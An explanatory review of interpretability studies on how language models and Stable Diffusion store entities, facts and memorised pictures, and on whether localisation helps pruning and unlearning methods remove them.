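Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier looked for the neurons that turn a name into facts, but did not find a compact set. In *Fact Finding* (2023), they studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Using about 1,500 athletes, they found that most of the model was not needed to recall the sport. For athletes with two-token names, MLP layers 2 to 6 could turn the combined first name and surname into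 the right sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set.

The simplest way to recognise a name is with a neuron that requires both parts. Let $M$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $J$ do the same for the surname Jordan. A neuron with the activation

$$\max(0,\; M + J - 1)$$

is active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The researchers tested a version of this idea in which several such neurons recognise each athlete, and each neuron serves several athletes. Each neuron would then add all the facts about an athlete at once, so the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan.

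They took nine facts the model knew about him and, one at a time, set each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average activation. For each pair of facts, they then compared the neurons' effects on the two answers. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

An entity neuron would produce the opposite result, since a neuron that controlled access to what the model knows about Michael Jordan would affect all nine facts. But the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Google DeepMind experiment covered one athlete in a different, smaller model. It started at layer 2, while 75 of the 200 top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 and 1. It also replaced activations with their average, a much milder change than reversing them. Running each group's test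 on the other group's model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

The investigation did find one neuron in layer 5 with a clear role, but it was tied to a sport rather than a person. It was generally more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Setting it to its average activation raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the error to 0.559. The error therefore rose more than three times as much with zero as with the average, which is another reason for caution about results obtained by multiplying an activation by −3. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

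Other tests suggested that the lookup happens in stages. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers reduced performance, so later layers use the results of earlier ones. A simple classifier also became steadily better at identifying the sport from the model's activations at each successive layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. If the model retrieves facts gradually, a neuron in layer 1 or 2 is more likely to help start the lookup than to contain its result. The researchers say they mostly failed in their larger aim of working out exactly how the lookup works.

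### Several layers and more than one route

No independent team appears to have repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiments yet, but a later study examined fact recall in two of the other models that Yona and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process an entity's name before the model can state a fact about it. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly.

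One of their example prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of her name and still get "German". They then tried to bypass layers before that point, filling the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the bypassed layers weren't necessary for this fact. If it answered "English", at least one of them was.

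On average, the name had to pass through about five layers in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Qwen3-8B. When Hochman and colleagues let the search use deeper layers, they found a different set that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 82.7% in Qwen3-8B. These routes were longer, and the researchers don't know whether the models normally use them.

They conclude that knowledge is distributed over several layers. But their experiment removed or kept whole layers, so it can't show how many neurons in each layer matter. Some of the necessary layers may also prepare or pass on information rather than store it. A single neuron in an early layer could still start the process.

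They also tested the idea of an entity code more directly, by trying to make the model spell out the entity's full name from its internal vector at each step of a route. This succeeded at any step on only 12.9% of the main routes in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1% in Qwen3-8B. These models can evidently retrieve a fact without first forming an identity that this method can read, although the vector may identify the entity in a form the method misses. Single-neuron effects were also weak in both models, so the result may not carry over to Qwen2.5-7B.

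## Subjects and memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion

It is often unclear whether a small set of neurons in a language model stores information about an entity or only gives access to it. Experiments on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, leave the same question unanswered for pictures. Zeroing about 1% of the weights in its attention layers can make it draw a particular cat, and switching off a few neurons can stop it from copying a training picture, but neither result shows where the model stores information about the cat or the picture.

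### How a prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, it receives a picture mixed with random noise, together with the picture's caption, and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and takes a series of steps, often 50. At each step it predicts the noise and removes part of it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 does this with a network of about 800 million weights, which works on a compressed version of the picture containing 16,384 numbers.

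The prompt enters through cross-attention. A separate network first turns the prompt into a text embedding, which has one vector for each token. Each cross-attention layer then uses three weight matrices. One computes a query from the features at each position in the picture, and the other two compute a key and a value from each token's vector. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer's output is

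$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match between a query and each key into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that the prompt contains "cat" and "pot", and that the query at one position matches the key for "cat" much better. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, that position receives 0.9 times the value of "cat" plus 0.1 times the value of "pot". In most models of this kind, text guides the picture only through these layers, as Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues note in *Finding NeMo* (2024), so they are an obvious place to look for weights tied to a concept.

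### Zeroing weights to draw a new subject

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for the weights in Stable Diffusion v1.4 that control how it draws a particular subject, such as one person's cat. They call these weights "concept neurons", although each is a single weight. They searched only the key and value matrices in the attention layers, because earlier work had found that these matter most for generating a subject.

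The search starts from a few photographs of the subject, usually three to five, and an invented word that stands for it. The loss $L$ has two parts. The first measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs from noise when the prompt contains the invented word. The second does the same for other pictures from the same category, so that the model doesn't start drawing every cat as the one in the photographs.

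They then ask which weights would lower the loss if they were closer to zero. Let $\theta$ be one weight, and multiply it by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1. The weight changes by $-(1-\alpha)\theta$, and for a small change the loss changes by that amount times its slope:

$$L(\alpha\theta) - L(\theta) \approx -(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Since $1-\alpha$ is positive, the loss falls when

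$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0 .$$

For example, suppose a weight is −0.4 and the slope is −0.5, so their product is 0.2. Shrinking the weight by a tenth moves it up by 0.04, to −0.36, and the loss falls by 0.02. If the weight were +0.4 with the same slope, the product would be −0.2, and shrinking the weight would raise the loss.

This test alone wouldn't pick out a small set. If the slopes were positive and negative equally often, about half of all weights would pass. The method therefore adds up the products at many points as the weights shrink and selects only weights whose total exceeds a cutoff. In practice, Liu and colleagues give every weight a scale factor that starts at 1, adjust the factors by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, and set a weight to zero if its factor has dropped far enough. The other weights keep their original values. As with the learned masks in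 GPT-2, the size of the set depends partly on a setting the researchers choose.

The derivation covers only slight shrinking of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that setting them to zero will work. But with the selected weights at zero, the model drew the subject in whatever scene the prompt described. The subject's outline also appeared in the attention map for the invented word, which records how strongly each position in the picture attends to that word. When the researchers fine-tuned the selected weights at high precision instead of zeroing them, the example pictures looked about equally good.

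Zeroing the weights selected for a cat together with those selected for a wooden pot made the model draw both. In one matrix, only 2.42% of the weights selected for either subject were selected for both. That is still more than the roughly 0.7% expected by chance if each set contained a random 1.32% of the matrix, the average share for one subject.

A mask of this kind takes little storage, since it is only a list of positions:

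| Method | Share of attention weights zeroed | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, one subject | 1.32% | 1.43 MB |
| Cones, two subjects | 2.43% | 3.41 MB |
| Cones, three subjects | 4.54% | 4.96 MB |
| Cones, four subjects | 7.01% | 7.75 MB |
| Custom Diffusion | none; retrains some attention weights | 72 MB |
| DreamBooth | none; retrains the whole model | 3.3 GB |

For one subject, the list takes 98% less space than Custom Diffusion's new weights. The pictures from Cones also followed the prompt slightly better than those from the other methods, but resembled the photographs slightly less than DreamBooth's did. With two or more subjects, Cones scored best on both measures after a further search refined the combined set. This advantage may not be reliable. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found Cones takes a lot of resources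 to train and is less likely to succeed as the number of subjects grows.

### Why the mask doesn't locate the cat

Liu and colleagues conclude that a small group of weights dominates how the model generates a subject. But before the search, the model had never learned to connect the invented word with this cat. The choice of which weights to remove creates that connection, so the search can't show where the model had already stored information about the cat.

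Setting the selected weights to zero makes the cat appear, which is also evidence against the idea that they store what the cat looks like. If they did, zeroing them should make the cat harder to draw, as in an ordinary ablation.

The information about the cat is largely in the list of positions. A 1.43-megabyte file can hold about 11 million bits, which is ample room to describe how one animal differs from the average cat. The rest of the model supplies general knowledge of fur, eyes and lighting. Cones is therefore good evidence that changing a small share of the weights can steer a large model towards a new entity. It does not show how many weights represent an entity the model learned in training, such as a celebrity or a landmark.

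Memorised training pictures avoid this difficulty, because the model learned them before anyone searched for them.

### Neurons that trigger a memorised picture

Stable Diffusion v1.4 sometimes copies a picture from its training data when given that picture's caption. An ordinary caption produces a different picture for each random starting noise, while a memorised one keeps producing the same picture. Researchers usually study a set of 500 memorised captions, taken from the web data the model was trained on. For some, the model copies the whole picture almost exactly, which is called verbatim memorisation. For others, it copies a template, such as the shape and position of a phone case, and varies the details.

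Hintersdorf and colleagues developed NeMo, a method for finding the neurons responsible for each copy. It searches the value matrices of seven cross-attention layers. A neuron here is one number in a token's value, together with the 768 weights that compute it. They chose these layers because switching off their value neurons stopped the copying, while switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not. Interfering with the keys often produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt.

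NeMo needs a quick test of whether the model is still copying. It runs only the first denoising step from ten different starting noises and compares the results. If they look unusually alike, the model is heading for the same picture each time. The cutoff comes from 50,000 ordinary captions. The search for neurons then has two stages:

1. NeMo compares each neuron's activation on the memorised caption with its mean and standard deviation on ordinary captions, much as Yona and colleagues did in Qwen2.5-7B. It switches off all neurons that are more than five standard deviations from their mean. If the model is still copying, NeMo lowers this cutoff, adds the most active neurons in each layer and tries again.
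2. It then switches the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. Any neuron that can be on without restoring the copy drops off the list.

The second stage reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim pictures, and from 674.5 to 21 for template pictures. For 28 captions, switching off a single neuron prevented a verbatim copy. Four neurons have about 3,100 weights in the value matrices, or 0.0004% of the model.

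The researchers measured similarity to the original picture with a score that is close to 1 for exact copies. For pictures memorised verbatim, the median score was 0.83 in the intact model, 0.80 with random neurons from the same layers switched off, and 0.09 with NeMo's neurons switched off. Switching off up to 750 neurons hardly changed the quality of pictures generated from ordinary captions. Making the selected neurons' activations negative had no further effect, so these results don't depend on reversing a signal, unlike those for the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B.

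Two neurons in the first layer, however, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. One was linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. About 30% of template copies depended on five neurons or fewer, while roughly a third involved 50 or more. For a few captions, the model kept copying even after the researchers had switched off over 100 neurons.

The second stage can also make a copy look more localised than it is. For example, a model might copy a picture only when neurons A and B are both on. NeMo starts with both off and turns A on. The copy doesn't return, so NeMo drops A from the list and leaves it on. When NeMo then turns B on, the copy returns, so B stays on the list. NeMo reports only B, but it would have reported only A if it had tested B first.

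Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. One of their comparisons supports this distinction, because adding four random tokens to a verbatim caption also reduced the median similarity to 0.09 without changing any weights. The model still stored the picture, since the original caption would have produced it. Low similarity after switching off neurons could likewise mean that the picture is still stored but the caption no longer triggers the copying.

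### Weights shared by many memorised pictures

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, searched a different part of the network. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and looked at individual weights in the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, the counterpart of an MLP layer's output matrix in a language model. Their score comes from Wanda, a method for deciding which weights to remove from a language model:

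$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert .$$

Each weight's score is $|W_{ij}| \, \lVert h_j\rVert$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output $i$ and $\lVert h_j\rVert$ is the overall size of neuron $j$'s activations on a set of memorised captions. For example, a weight of −0.5 from a neuron with activations of size 4 scores 2. For each output, the researchers took the 1% of weights with the highest scores and kept only those that scored higher on the memorised captions than on an empty prompt. They combined the results from several early denoising steps and set the selected weights to zero.

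Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorised pictures share a small region of the network. They drew ten groups of ten captions and ran the search on each. The resulting sets of weights overlapped heavily, especially in certain layers, whereas they should have differed if each picture had its own weights. Removing the weights found with one group also greatly reduced copying for captions outside that group. The ten pruned models produced similar pictures from the same starting noise. If the conclusion is right, the weights belong to a general response to memorised captions and are not specific to any one picture.

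The scoring method may account for part of this overlap. The size of a weight doesn't depend on the prompt, so an unusually large weight will rank near the top for almost any prompt. When Liao and colleagues used a similar score on the key and value matrices of cross-attention layers, about 53% of the weights they selected were the same for every prompt. They therefore excluded weights that were also selected for 20 unrelated prompts before training the rest on a new subject.

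The comparison with an empty prompt only partly solves the problem. The weight's size is on both sides and cancels out, so the comparison tests only whether the neuron is more active for memorised captions than for no text. Many neurons could pass this test with any ordinary caption. Overlap between sets selected for ordinary captions would be a better baseline.

The effect on captions outside the group is stronger evidence for a shared response, because it doesn't depend on the overlap. Chavhan and colleagues also tested pictures that the model memorised during later fine-tuning, on a set of photographs in which 100 pictures each appeared 50 times. An established procedure for finding copied pictures flagged 9 of the 100 as memorised, 8 of them correctly. After pruning, it flagged none. The numbers are small, but the pruning method evidently isn't limited to the standard list of 500 captions.

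### Pictures that survive pruning

Researchers tested both methods mainly by giving the pruned model a caption and checking whether it reproduced the memorised picture. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2026), including Hintersdorf and Struppek, who led the NeMo study, used a stricter test to see whether any other input could still bring the pictures back. They kept the pruned model's weights fixed and optimised text embeddings directly, so the inputs did not have to correspond to any written prompt.

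The table gives the share of verbatim pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 copied at least once in ten attempts:

| Model | Original caption | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | not needed |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda-based pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Intact, pictures it had not memorised | 0% | at most 2% |

The last row matters because an optimised embedding can itself carry information about the picture, just as the mask in Cones carried information about the cat. An embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that with enough searching they could make the model reproduce any picture, including ones it had not memorised. They therefore limited the search so that it almost never reproduced pictures the model had not memorised. Under the same limit, the search easily reproduced the memorised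 pictures, so the pruned models must still have held much of their content.

The results were similar in Stable Diffusion v2.0, although that test covered only 32 pictures. All of them were recovered after NeMo, and 53% were recovered after Wanda-based pruning.

The pruned weights did matter for ordinary use, because a search restricted to written prompts recovered none of the pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 after either kind of pruning. In the terms used for language models, pruning blocked access to the pictures through text but left much of their stored content in place.

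To check whether a single round of pruning had missed some of a picture's weights, the researchers ran NeMo again on the inputs that had brought the pictures back, removed the neurons it found, and repeated this up to five times. New embeddings still recovered at least 99% of the pictures after every round.

Removing more weights with the Wanda-based method worked better but damaged the model. Removing 2% of the weights in the searched matrices reduced recovery to 54%, removing 5% reduced it to 8%, and removing 10% reduced it to 1%. Over the same range, a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 18.2 to 37.3, compared with 14.4 for the intact model. The gradual decline in recovery is consistent with many weights contributing to each picture. But at 10%, some pictures may have been lost to general damage rather than to the removal of weights that stored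 them.

### One picture, many sets of weights

To test localisation more directly, Kowalczuk and colleagues then found 100 different embeddings that produced the same memorised picture. If the picture depended on a fixed set of weights, NeMo and the Wanda-based method should select roughly the same set for each embedding. For comparison, they used 100 captions of different memorised pictures.

They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights selected for both of two inputs by the number selected for either. For the single picture, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers with the Wanda-based method, while with NeMo it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. The figures for different pictures were similar. NeMo's high figures are also misleading because the researchers counted agreement as perfect when the method selected no weights for either input, and NeMo selected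 no weights at all in three of the seven layers.

This fits the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues had reported, since both studies found that the selected weights depend little on which picture the model is copying. Chavhan and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that memorised pictures share a region. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the weights selected for the same picture agreed no more than those selected for different pictures, and took this as a sign that memorisation isn't local. Neither result supports the idea that each picture has its own small set of weights.

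The agreement test used 100 embeddings, all for the same picture, and its results might not hold for other pictures. The embeddings were also artificial, so the activations they cause may differ from those in normal use. Both methods select weights based on activations, so they would then disagree even if the final steps of copying always used the same weights.

The scores may also not show some dependence on the picture. When Kowalczuk and colleagues selected weights for each picture separately, rather than for all 500 captions together, the Wanda-based method left 46% of the pictures recoverable instead of about 72%. So a shared response can't be the whole explanation.

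### Does removal require changing every weight?

Because pruning had failed, the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights. For each memorised picture, they trained the model to produce similar pictures, not copies, from many different inputs. They trained it on ordinary pictures at the same time. Afterwards, optimised embeddings recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures, and general picture quality did not decline. The one picture still recovered had been duplicated many times in the training data.

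Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that removing a memorised picture requires changing the whole model because memorisation is not local. The experiment shows that changing all the weights can remove a picture, but not how many weights needed to change. Most may have moved slightly without contributing to the removal.

The methods also differed in more than the number of weights. Fine-tuning used many inputs per picture, while the pruning methods were mostly applied to the original captions. This difference seems to matter a great deal. SISS, an earlier method by Alberti and colleagues, also fine-tunes the entire denoising network to remove a picture, but doesn't train it against such a range of inputs. Optimised embeddings still recovered 39% of the pictures after SISS. (For 9 of the 112 pictures, the researchers could not prepare the data that SISS needs, so those pictures stayed in the model.)

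A fairer comparison would use the same range of inputs but let only a small set of weights change. The closest test used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank update that is added to them. Its failure to remove the pictures is evidence against removing them with a low-rank change, but not against removing them by changing a small number of well-chosen weights.

### From single pictures to concepts

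A memorised picture is much narrower than a concept, a distinction Kowalczuk and colleagues also make. Removing a memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, whereas removing the concept of a car should prevent it from drawing any. A person lies somewhere in between. The caption of one memorised picture, "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", names an author. A model could lose its copy of that picture and still draw her, or copy the picture perfectly and be unable to draw her in any other setting.

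The failure to localise single pictures doesn't show that concepts are spread out too. A picture combines a face, clothes, lettering and a layout, and weights for all of these may contribute to the copy. The representation of one person could be more compact than that of a complete picture of them. It could also be less compact, because it has to work for different poses, ages and styles.

Template pictures are somewhat closer to concepts than verbatim copies are, since only part of the picture is fixed. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared only the foregrounds of these pictures with the originals. With optimised embeddings, the model copied the foreground in 35% of cases after NeMo and 24% after Wanda-based pruning, against 7% for pictures it had not memorised. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the rate to 7%. The pattern is the same as for verbatim copies, but weaker.

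The weights removed to get rid of memorised pictures evidently also help to draw the people and things those pictures show. The researchers pruned heavily, removing 10% of the weights with the Wanda-based method, and then prompted the model with reworded versions of the memorised captions. The new pictures were much worse and matched the captions less well, with the match score falling from 0.37 to 0.33.

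The test applies to concepts more readily than the numbers do. A search that starts from one prompt finds weights on the path from that prompt, and blocking that path is enough to pass any test that uses the same prompt. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used two methods designed to erase concepts on memorised pictures, the original captions produced copies of only 11% and 29% of the pictures, but optimised embeddings recovered 98% and 97%. The methods may do better on the broad concepts they were built for. Still, anyone who claims to have found the weights for a person in an image generator would need to show that the person does not appear when requested in a different form.

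## Facts confined to known weights by training

Nobody knows where a trained model holds a fact, so nobody can check whether a localisation method has found the right place. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one method against another is circular. Two methods could both pick neurons 1 to 10 for a fact when the model relies on neurons 20 to 30. Ablation doesn't settle the matter either, because removing many different sets of weights can break the same answer, as the repeated searches in GPT-2 showed.

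A researcher can first choose part of a network, then train the network so that it can learn certain facts only by changing the weights in that part. The researcher then knows where those facts are stored and can use that location to grade a localisation or unlearning method.

### Letting chosen text change only chosen weights

In ordinary training, each piece of text yields a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which every weight should change. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies the gradient by a weight mask that depends on the text. For a text $x$, weight $\theta_i$ changes to

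$$\theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gradient for that weight, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i(x)$ is 0 or 1. Suppose that four weights have the gradient (0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3), the step size is 0.1 and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). The second weight rises by 0.04, the fourth falls by 0.03, and the other two stay as they were.

The mask controls which weights change when the network trains on a text, but all four weights still help compute the output. The network can therefore learn a fact by changing only the chosen weights and still need the others to produce an answer from it.

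A later variant, Selective Gradient Masking, also trains the rest of the network to manage without the chosen weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used it to collect knowledge of biology in a small part of a language model. It treats the training text in three ways:

| Training text | Chosen weights while the model reads it | Weights that change |
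|---|---|---|
| Biology | active | only the chosen weights |
| A random tenth of all other text | set to zero | only the other weights |
| The remaining text | active | all weights |

The labels don't have to be complete. Cloud and colleagues described an "absorption effect", and Wybitul and colleagues suspect that it extended to the medicine and chemistry articles in their data, which contain some unlabelled biology.

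*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) had already used a simpler form of confinement to test localisation methods. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Chang's team chose a percentage of the neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only those until the model could recite certain passages. A good method should then find these neurons. A second benchmark tested the methods under more realistic conditions, by deleting the neurons they identified. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but deleting them often affected the model's memory of other passages too.

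Boglioni and colleagues also cite the finding that these methods select largely the same neurons for different memorised passages. As with the memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion, the passages may really share neurons, or the methods may tend to select neurons involved in reciting anything.

Chang and colleagues updated only the chosen neurons during fine-tuning and included no general text to preserve the model's other abilities. They also worked with whole neurons, so they couldn't test whether a method finds the right individual weights.

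### Six groups of invented people

Boglioni and colleagues built their test on two open models from the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took 1,200 profiles of invented people from a collection in which each person's details appear in made-up articles, social media posts and reviews. They divided the people into six groups of 200 and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights available for masking, with no weight in two groups. (The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks were not available.)

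They then continued training the models. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. The training data contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them.

After this training, the models could answer questions about many of the people, and most of their scores on general tests had barely changed. But models trained on the same data without masks learned more of the details, so confining the facts to known weights made them harder to learn.

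Each group's random mask includes only a small share of the weights, but nearly every neuron in the masked layers helps store every group. A neuron with 10,000 weights, for example, would have about 500 of them in each mask. The researchers also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads and found no significant difference in how much the models memorised. A network can evidently store the same facts in scattered weights or in whole neurons and heads if training forces it to.

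The smallest share that worked was 5%. With 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough to be useful, more probably because gradient descent struggles to build a working memory when it can change so few weights than because the weights lacked space. In the larger model, 1% is roughly 60 million weights, which could hold about 120 million bits at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. That is 600,000 bits per person, and a ten-digit phone number takes about 33.

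Five per cent of the larger model is roughly 300 million weights, or 1.5 million for each of the 200 people in a group. This average isn't an estimate of how many weights one person needs, because the researchers chose the 5 per cent share and masked people in groups. Each person's details might occupy a few weights or all 300 million.

### Grading removal against the true weights

The researchers assigned three groups to a forget set, whose details an unlearning method should remove, and three to a retain set, whose details it should leave alone. The forget groups' weights together make up 15% of the weights available for masking. The researchers ran a test for each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number), in which a method had to remove that detail for 100 people and keep it for 100 others.

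To see whether a method had changed the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score $s$, such as the size of its change. They then calculated the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which equals

$$P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}}),$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight inside the forget groups' masks and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random weight outside them. Suppose that two weights inside changed by 5 and 3, and two outside changed by 4 and 1. The weight inside changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask scores 0.5.

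They compared three existing methods with one that had an unfair advantage:

- SimNPO trains the model away from the answers it should forget and isn't limited to any part of the network.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- AlphaEdit edits MLP output matrices, here in five early to middle layers.
- OracleGrad receives the true masks and may change only those weights. It raises the model's error on the details to forget and lowers it on the details to keep.

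The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still produced:

| Method | Localisation score (AUC) | Details to forget | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

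OracleGrad's localisation score is high by design. SimNPO's score of 0.515 is more informative, because SimNPO removed most of the answers without concentrating its changes on the weights that held them. Its scores were between 0.512 and 0.516 for both models and all four kinds of detail.

A low AUC doesn't always mean that a method changed the wrong weights. A method that changed 3% of the right weights and no others would also score 0.515, because the other 97% would tie with the unchanged weights outside the target set. This is unlikely to explain SimNPO's score, since SimNPO can change any weight. It could have explained the scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which change only certain modules, but Boglioni and colleagues also scored these two methods within the modules they can change and found no improvement.

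In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

The methods also differed in how much of the deleted knowledge later came back. For email addresses, much of it returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO and least after OracleGrad. OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO disappeared for phone and licence numbers. The details that returned after SimNPO tended to belong to the same people as those that returned after OracleGrad, so some details may be harder to remove than others.

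Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make removal more robust. Their results are consistent with this, but OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in two other ways. It has a different training objective, and it can change only 15% of the maskable weights, which may by itself limit the damage. They report no run in which OracleGrad's objective acts on a random 15% of those weights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from the benefit of changing fewer.

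### From a chosen 5% to an ordinary model

A network can hold facts about a group of people in a small share of its weights, and those weights can be chosen arbitrarily. Six random sets with no weights in common all worked.

This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would settle on one such set. Without a mask, the gradient for a text about a person usually has non-zero entries throughout the network, and training changes all of those weights a little. Each fact ends up in every entry of the matrix this way in the linear associative memory described earlier. The unmasked models also learned the details more easily, and nothing in ordinary training favors confinement.

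Boglioni and colleagues also accept that ordinary models may not store memorised text in a very localised way. They suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training so that nobody has to search for it later. LACUNA is therefore a good test of methods meant to find the right weights, but it can't show what share of an ordinary model represents a person.

### Does knowing the location help?

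Researchers also disagree about whether location matters for removing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this for unlearning, much as Hase and colleagues had for editing. Boglioni and colleagues summarise both studies as finding that success did not depend causally on targeting the weights that localisation had selected. Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their lookup layers.

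These studies all relied on methods that infer where a fact is stored. If targeting an inferred location doesn't help, either location doesn't matter or the method inferred the wrong one. To tell which, researchers need facts whose location is known.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They inserted invented facts either through the model's own weights or through a LoRA update added to them. Their localisation score identified which route had been used with an AUC of 0.981. They then tried to remove 36 facts by changing about 6 million weights on one route or the other. Removal worked better on the route that held the fact in only 17 of the 36 cases.

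The number of matches is close to chance, but LoRA was the better place to intervene in 35 of 36 cases. If half of the facts had entered by each route, as the 18 pairs in the localisation test suggest, there had to be 17 or 19 matches, whatever the reason for LoRA's advantage. The experiment shows that a correctly found location can be the worse place to intervene, but not that location is irrelevant in general, because one route may have been much easier to train than the other.

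Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing which neurons' output weights to change, including random choice. They scored each method by the forgetting it achieved minus the damage it caused. For facts derived from TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, they used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with two unlearning objectives, NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO. Under both objectives, random choice scored higher than seven of the other nine methods.

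On the LACUNA model with 7 billion weights, the random choice of neurons came ninth of ten under NPO and last under SimNPO. LACUNA scatters each group's weights evenly over the neurons, so choosing neurons can hardly capture more than a proportional share of them. The informed methods must therefore have gained their advantage from something other than locating those weights, perhaps by picking neurons with more influence on the answers.

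The ranking also depended on the objective. With the same model and facts, one causal method ranked first of ten under NPO and eighth under SimNPO. The best weights to change therefore depend partly on how a researcher plans to change them, so a list of the weights that hold a fact isn't enough to identify them.

### The case for locating parts before removal

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLUE* that localisation fails when it groups together parts that serve different purposes. Their method finds one circuit for the knowledge to remove and another for an ability to keep. It treats the connections in each circuit as AND and OR gates, then uses a logic solver to look for changes that break the first circuit but leave the second intact.

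If the unwanted answers need parts A and B, and the wanted ability needs B and C, changing A alone is enough to stop the unwanted answers. If the unwanted answers need only B, the solver finds a conflict, because any change to B also harms the wanted ability. CLUE trains the parts with no conflict only to forget, and the conflicting parts both to forget and to preserve the ability.

In one test, Chen and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B-beta and to keep its ability to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table compares CLUE with WAGLE, an earlier localisation method, and with fine-tuning the whole model on CLUE's forgetting objective:

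| Model | Weights changed | Hazardous questions right | Sentiment right | General tests right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE did better than the other methods here and in most of the other comparisons. Part of its lead on sentiment comes from extra training on that task, which is how its accuracy could rise above the original model's. Accuracy on general tests, which CLUE didn't train on, fell by more than a third under every method.

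The results offer no support for a small fraction. CLUE changed more than half of the weights, and its targets were broad topics, not entities. Before unlearning, 3.7% of the model's components served only the hazardous knowledge in this test, while 44% served both that knowledge and sentiment. (A component here can be a whole matrix or MLP layer.)

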